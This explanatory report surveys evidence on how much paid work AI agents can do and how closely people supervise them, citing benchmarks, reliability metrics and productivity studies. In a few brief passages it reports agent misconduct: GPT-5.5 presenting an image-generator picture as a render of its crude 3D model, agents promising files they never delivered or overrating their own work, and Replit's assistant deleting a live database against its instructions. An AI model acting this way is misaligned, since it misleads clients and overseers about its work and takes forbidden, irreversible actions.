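Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons for rejecting work in about 400 evaluations. Of the deliverables, 46 per cent were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete, 18 per cent had corrupt or unusable files, and 15 per cent had parts that were inconsistent with each other. A deliverable could have more than one of these faults. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

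Anyone who opened the files would notice many of these faults. Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when this meant watching a video or playing a game. GDPval has some evidence for this too. GPT-5 lost there mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Telling it to convert its files to images and look at them removed the squares. Together with some other changes to the instructions, this raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Serious formatting errors remained in 64 per cent of its slide presentations, down from 86 per cent.

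The other models lost on GDPval most often because they did not follow the instructions fully. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not provide it. About 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing work would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a patient the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. An average win rate does not reflect how serious such mistakes are, since one of them could outweigh the savings from many good spreadsheets.

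Newer models make mistakes that are harder to see. For an apartment project in the Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. Fable 5 did much better on a project to redesign an engagement ring, but up close, the prongs holding the stone were not of professional quality. The Center for AI Safety writes that none of the three Fable 5 pieces it chose as illustrations would be accepted as finished work.

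Automatic judges also miss faults like these. The Center built an AI judge that could open and inspect files, and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a judge can help to track progress. But a company that relied on it to decide what to send to clients would have sent a lot of unacceptable work.

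### How much paid work do the tests cover?

None of these scores measures the share of all paid work that agents can do. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded anything that required physical labour, a team, conversations with the client, or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded most legal work, to protect people's private information. Some of these exclusions probably make the score too low as an estimate for freelance work in general, and others make it too high.

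People in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of all American wages, but the test covers only part of their work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations in which at least 60 per cent of the work was digital, and used GPT-4o to decide which tasks counted as digital. The list includes registered nurses, pharmacists and supervisors of police detectives. A good score in nursing means that a model can produce the documents a nurse writes, not that it can care for a patient. The published tasks match 208 of the 1,470 work tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The test also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential data, specialised company software or communication with other people.

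A broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. It used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. But it included only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so it can't show what share of all work those tasks make up.

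Almost all these tests also consist of separate tasks, each with a single set of instructions. Brand and Burnham note that people at work usually go back and forth to find out what is wanted, and must keep a company's policies and plans in mind. They expect high scores to mean that AI is useful for isolated tasks, not that it could take over a whole profession. That may be one reason why, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out, models overtook the human standard on GDPval while AI's economic effects stayed small.

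The tests also leave out responsibility for the result. If the earbuds animations had disappointed the client, the freelancer could have fixed them, returned the money or lost future business. An agent has nothing of its own to lose, so the loss falls on whoever used it. An agent with a success rate of 15.8 per cent also couldn't simply take over 15.8 per cent of a client's projects, because the client would need to know beforehand which ones it would get right, or check them all afterwards. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

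## What do people hand to agents, and how much supervision remains?

Tests show what an agent can do when a researcher chooses the task and checks the result. The weak form of the second claim, that people can trust agents to work unsupervised only on trivial tasks, is about ordinary use. The companies that sell the agents hold the largest records of that use.

### What agents work on, and how closely people watch

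Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. Sales, finance, customer service and other fields each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting actions exaggerates programming's lead, because an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times, while one that sends a reminder counts once.

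Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from a threshold of under 25 minutes in late September 2025. These figures measure computer time, so they aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, but few large jobs can be done in 45 seconds.

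By default, users have to approve each action Claude Code takes. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked.

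In the wider sample, people supervised harder work less. A person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people trusted agents alone only with trivial tasks, we would expect human involvement to rise with complexity. People may not want to approve hundreds of steps one by one, or experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But customers may review the finished work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

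The stakes were mostly low. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though a long job can involve hundreds of actions and so could include a few of these. Reversible tasks can still be difficult. Writing a good compiler takes expert work, even though a programmer can throw away a bad one and lose only the time and money spent on it.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 put the average user's time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

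### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. Slow adoption is unlikely to explain the remaining supervision, because OpenAI's researchers have early access to the newest models and strong reasons to use them.

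If agents succeeded at 70 per cent of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35 per cent without anyone stepping in. But stepping in could mean anything from giving a one-line answer to saving a failing task, and some agents that received help might have succeeded without it. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Naam estimates that agents can work unaided for about 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, far less than the two hours or so that agents at OpenAI manage at 50 per cent. Someone who needs the work to be right 80 per cent of the time should therefore hand over much smaller jobs than someone who can accept failure half the time.

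High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic likewise counted the research that Claude "led" as work under human supervision.

Agents now provide more of the technical help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This work is not trivial, because finding a fault in a large training system takes expert knowledge. Researchers can soon tell whether the advice was right by whether the experiment runs.

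### Why average success is a poor guide to supervision

Suppose two agents both succeed 80 per cent of the time. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails on the other 20, so its users can learn which jobs to keep for themselves. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance on every task, so its users can't predict which jobs it will fail, and its chance of getting the same job right five days in a row is only 33 per cent.

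Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with the formula

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so consistency is useful only alongside a measure of success.

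Consistency is one of four parts of reliability in their scheme. Robustness means an agent still works when a tool fails or the user words the request differently. Predictability means its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety concerns how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 in customer service, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because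 a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but this doesn't always help a user decide what to check. If an agent reports 80 per cent confidence in each of 100 jobs and succeeds at 80, its estimate is accurate, but the user still has to check all 100 to find the 20 failures. If it had reported lower confidence in those 20, the user could have checked only those. On the assistant tasks, models had not become noticeably better at reporting lower confidence in their failures than in their successes, and some of the newest were worse.

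Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers also mention that the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database, even though its instructions forbade it.

The study covers only two tests, with one scaffold for each, and none of the models released that autumn. The gap between reliability and success must also narrow as success rates approach 100 per cent. An agent that succeeded 99 per cent of the time on every task would score 0.96 for consistency. But the gap still matters at the success rates agents now have on long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable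 working on its own.

### Do developers with agents get more done?

Agents would save no time if supervising them took as long as doing the work. METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, suggested that using AI could even slow developers down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

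That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part before, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. Among the 47 new recruits, it cut the time by an estimated 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

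METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the first trial showed that they can be wrong about this.

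Studies of company records don't have to rely on volunteers, though companies don't assign the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

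The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this estimate, AI had multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

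The size of the effect is uncertain. The gain averaged about 22 per cent over all the months in which people used AI. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was clearly different from zero. These averages may understate a benefit that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and it took about nine months to double.

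The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and about 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

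At a company that sells software to other businesses, nearly a third of proposed code changes got no human review when AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate would not reveal faults that take longer to appear. They describe the company as unusually favourable because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and they treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

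### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. The estimates below are for someone who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone.

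| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and neither is a good substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, this means

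Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, X is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort. If all three start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24 per cent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent, unless people also had more time or AI took over some of their part.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. More of the new apps had hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also omit much of the software that companies write for their own use, where agents could be adding value.

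### Why does so much supervision remain?

Use of agents is modest partly because firms adapt slowly. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Even with unlimited tools and an order to double output, the company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months. Such delays are also central to Acemoglu's low forecast for automation.

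But firms' slowness can't explain why OpenAI's researchers still intervene in long tasks, or why one company gained so much more in new projects than in old ones with the same managers and target. A more likely reason for that difference is that agents cope less well with old code, which can depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only cause. Either way, some supervision remains because agents still fail without it.

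Programmers use agents much more than other professionals do, partly because they can check an agent's work easily by running the program. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take considerable effort and sometimes require the same expertise as doing it. A lawyer who has to reread every case an agent cites may save little time even if all the citations are correct.

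Checking an agent's work is worthwhile when it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a professional whose time costs $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to review a task and catches every error. If the agent fails 5 per cent of the time, the $25 review is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $500. If the agent fails only 0.5 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to $5,000. People can therefore stop checking low-stakes work long before agents become perfect, but they would still check a million-dollar payment.

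If a reviewer catches only half the errors, then at a 5 per cent failure rate the review is worth paying for only if a mistake would cost more than $1,000. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing volume of code can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have abandoned human review altogether. For example, the software company StrongDM includes a rule in its agents' instructions that people must not review the code.

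How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it fails and how easily those failures can be found. An agent that fails often can still be useful if a computer finds the failures. The weak form of the claim is therefore wrong to the extent that it relies on triviality to determine what people can leave to an agent. A week of programming with thorough automatic tests may need less human attention than a two-minute refund to a customer. But the evidence supports the claim's caution about long tasks with vague goals and no quick way to check the results, where even the researchers who build these agents still step in.
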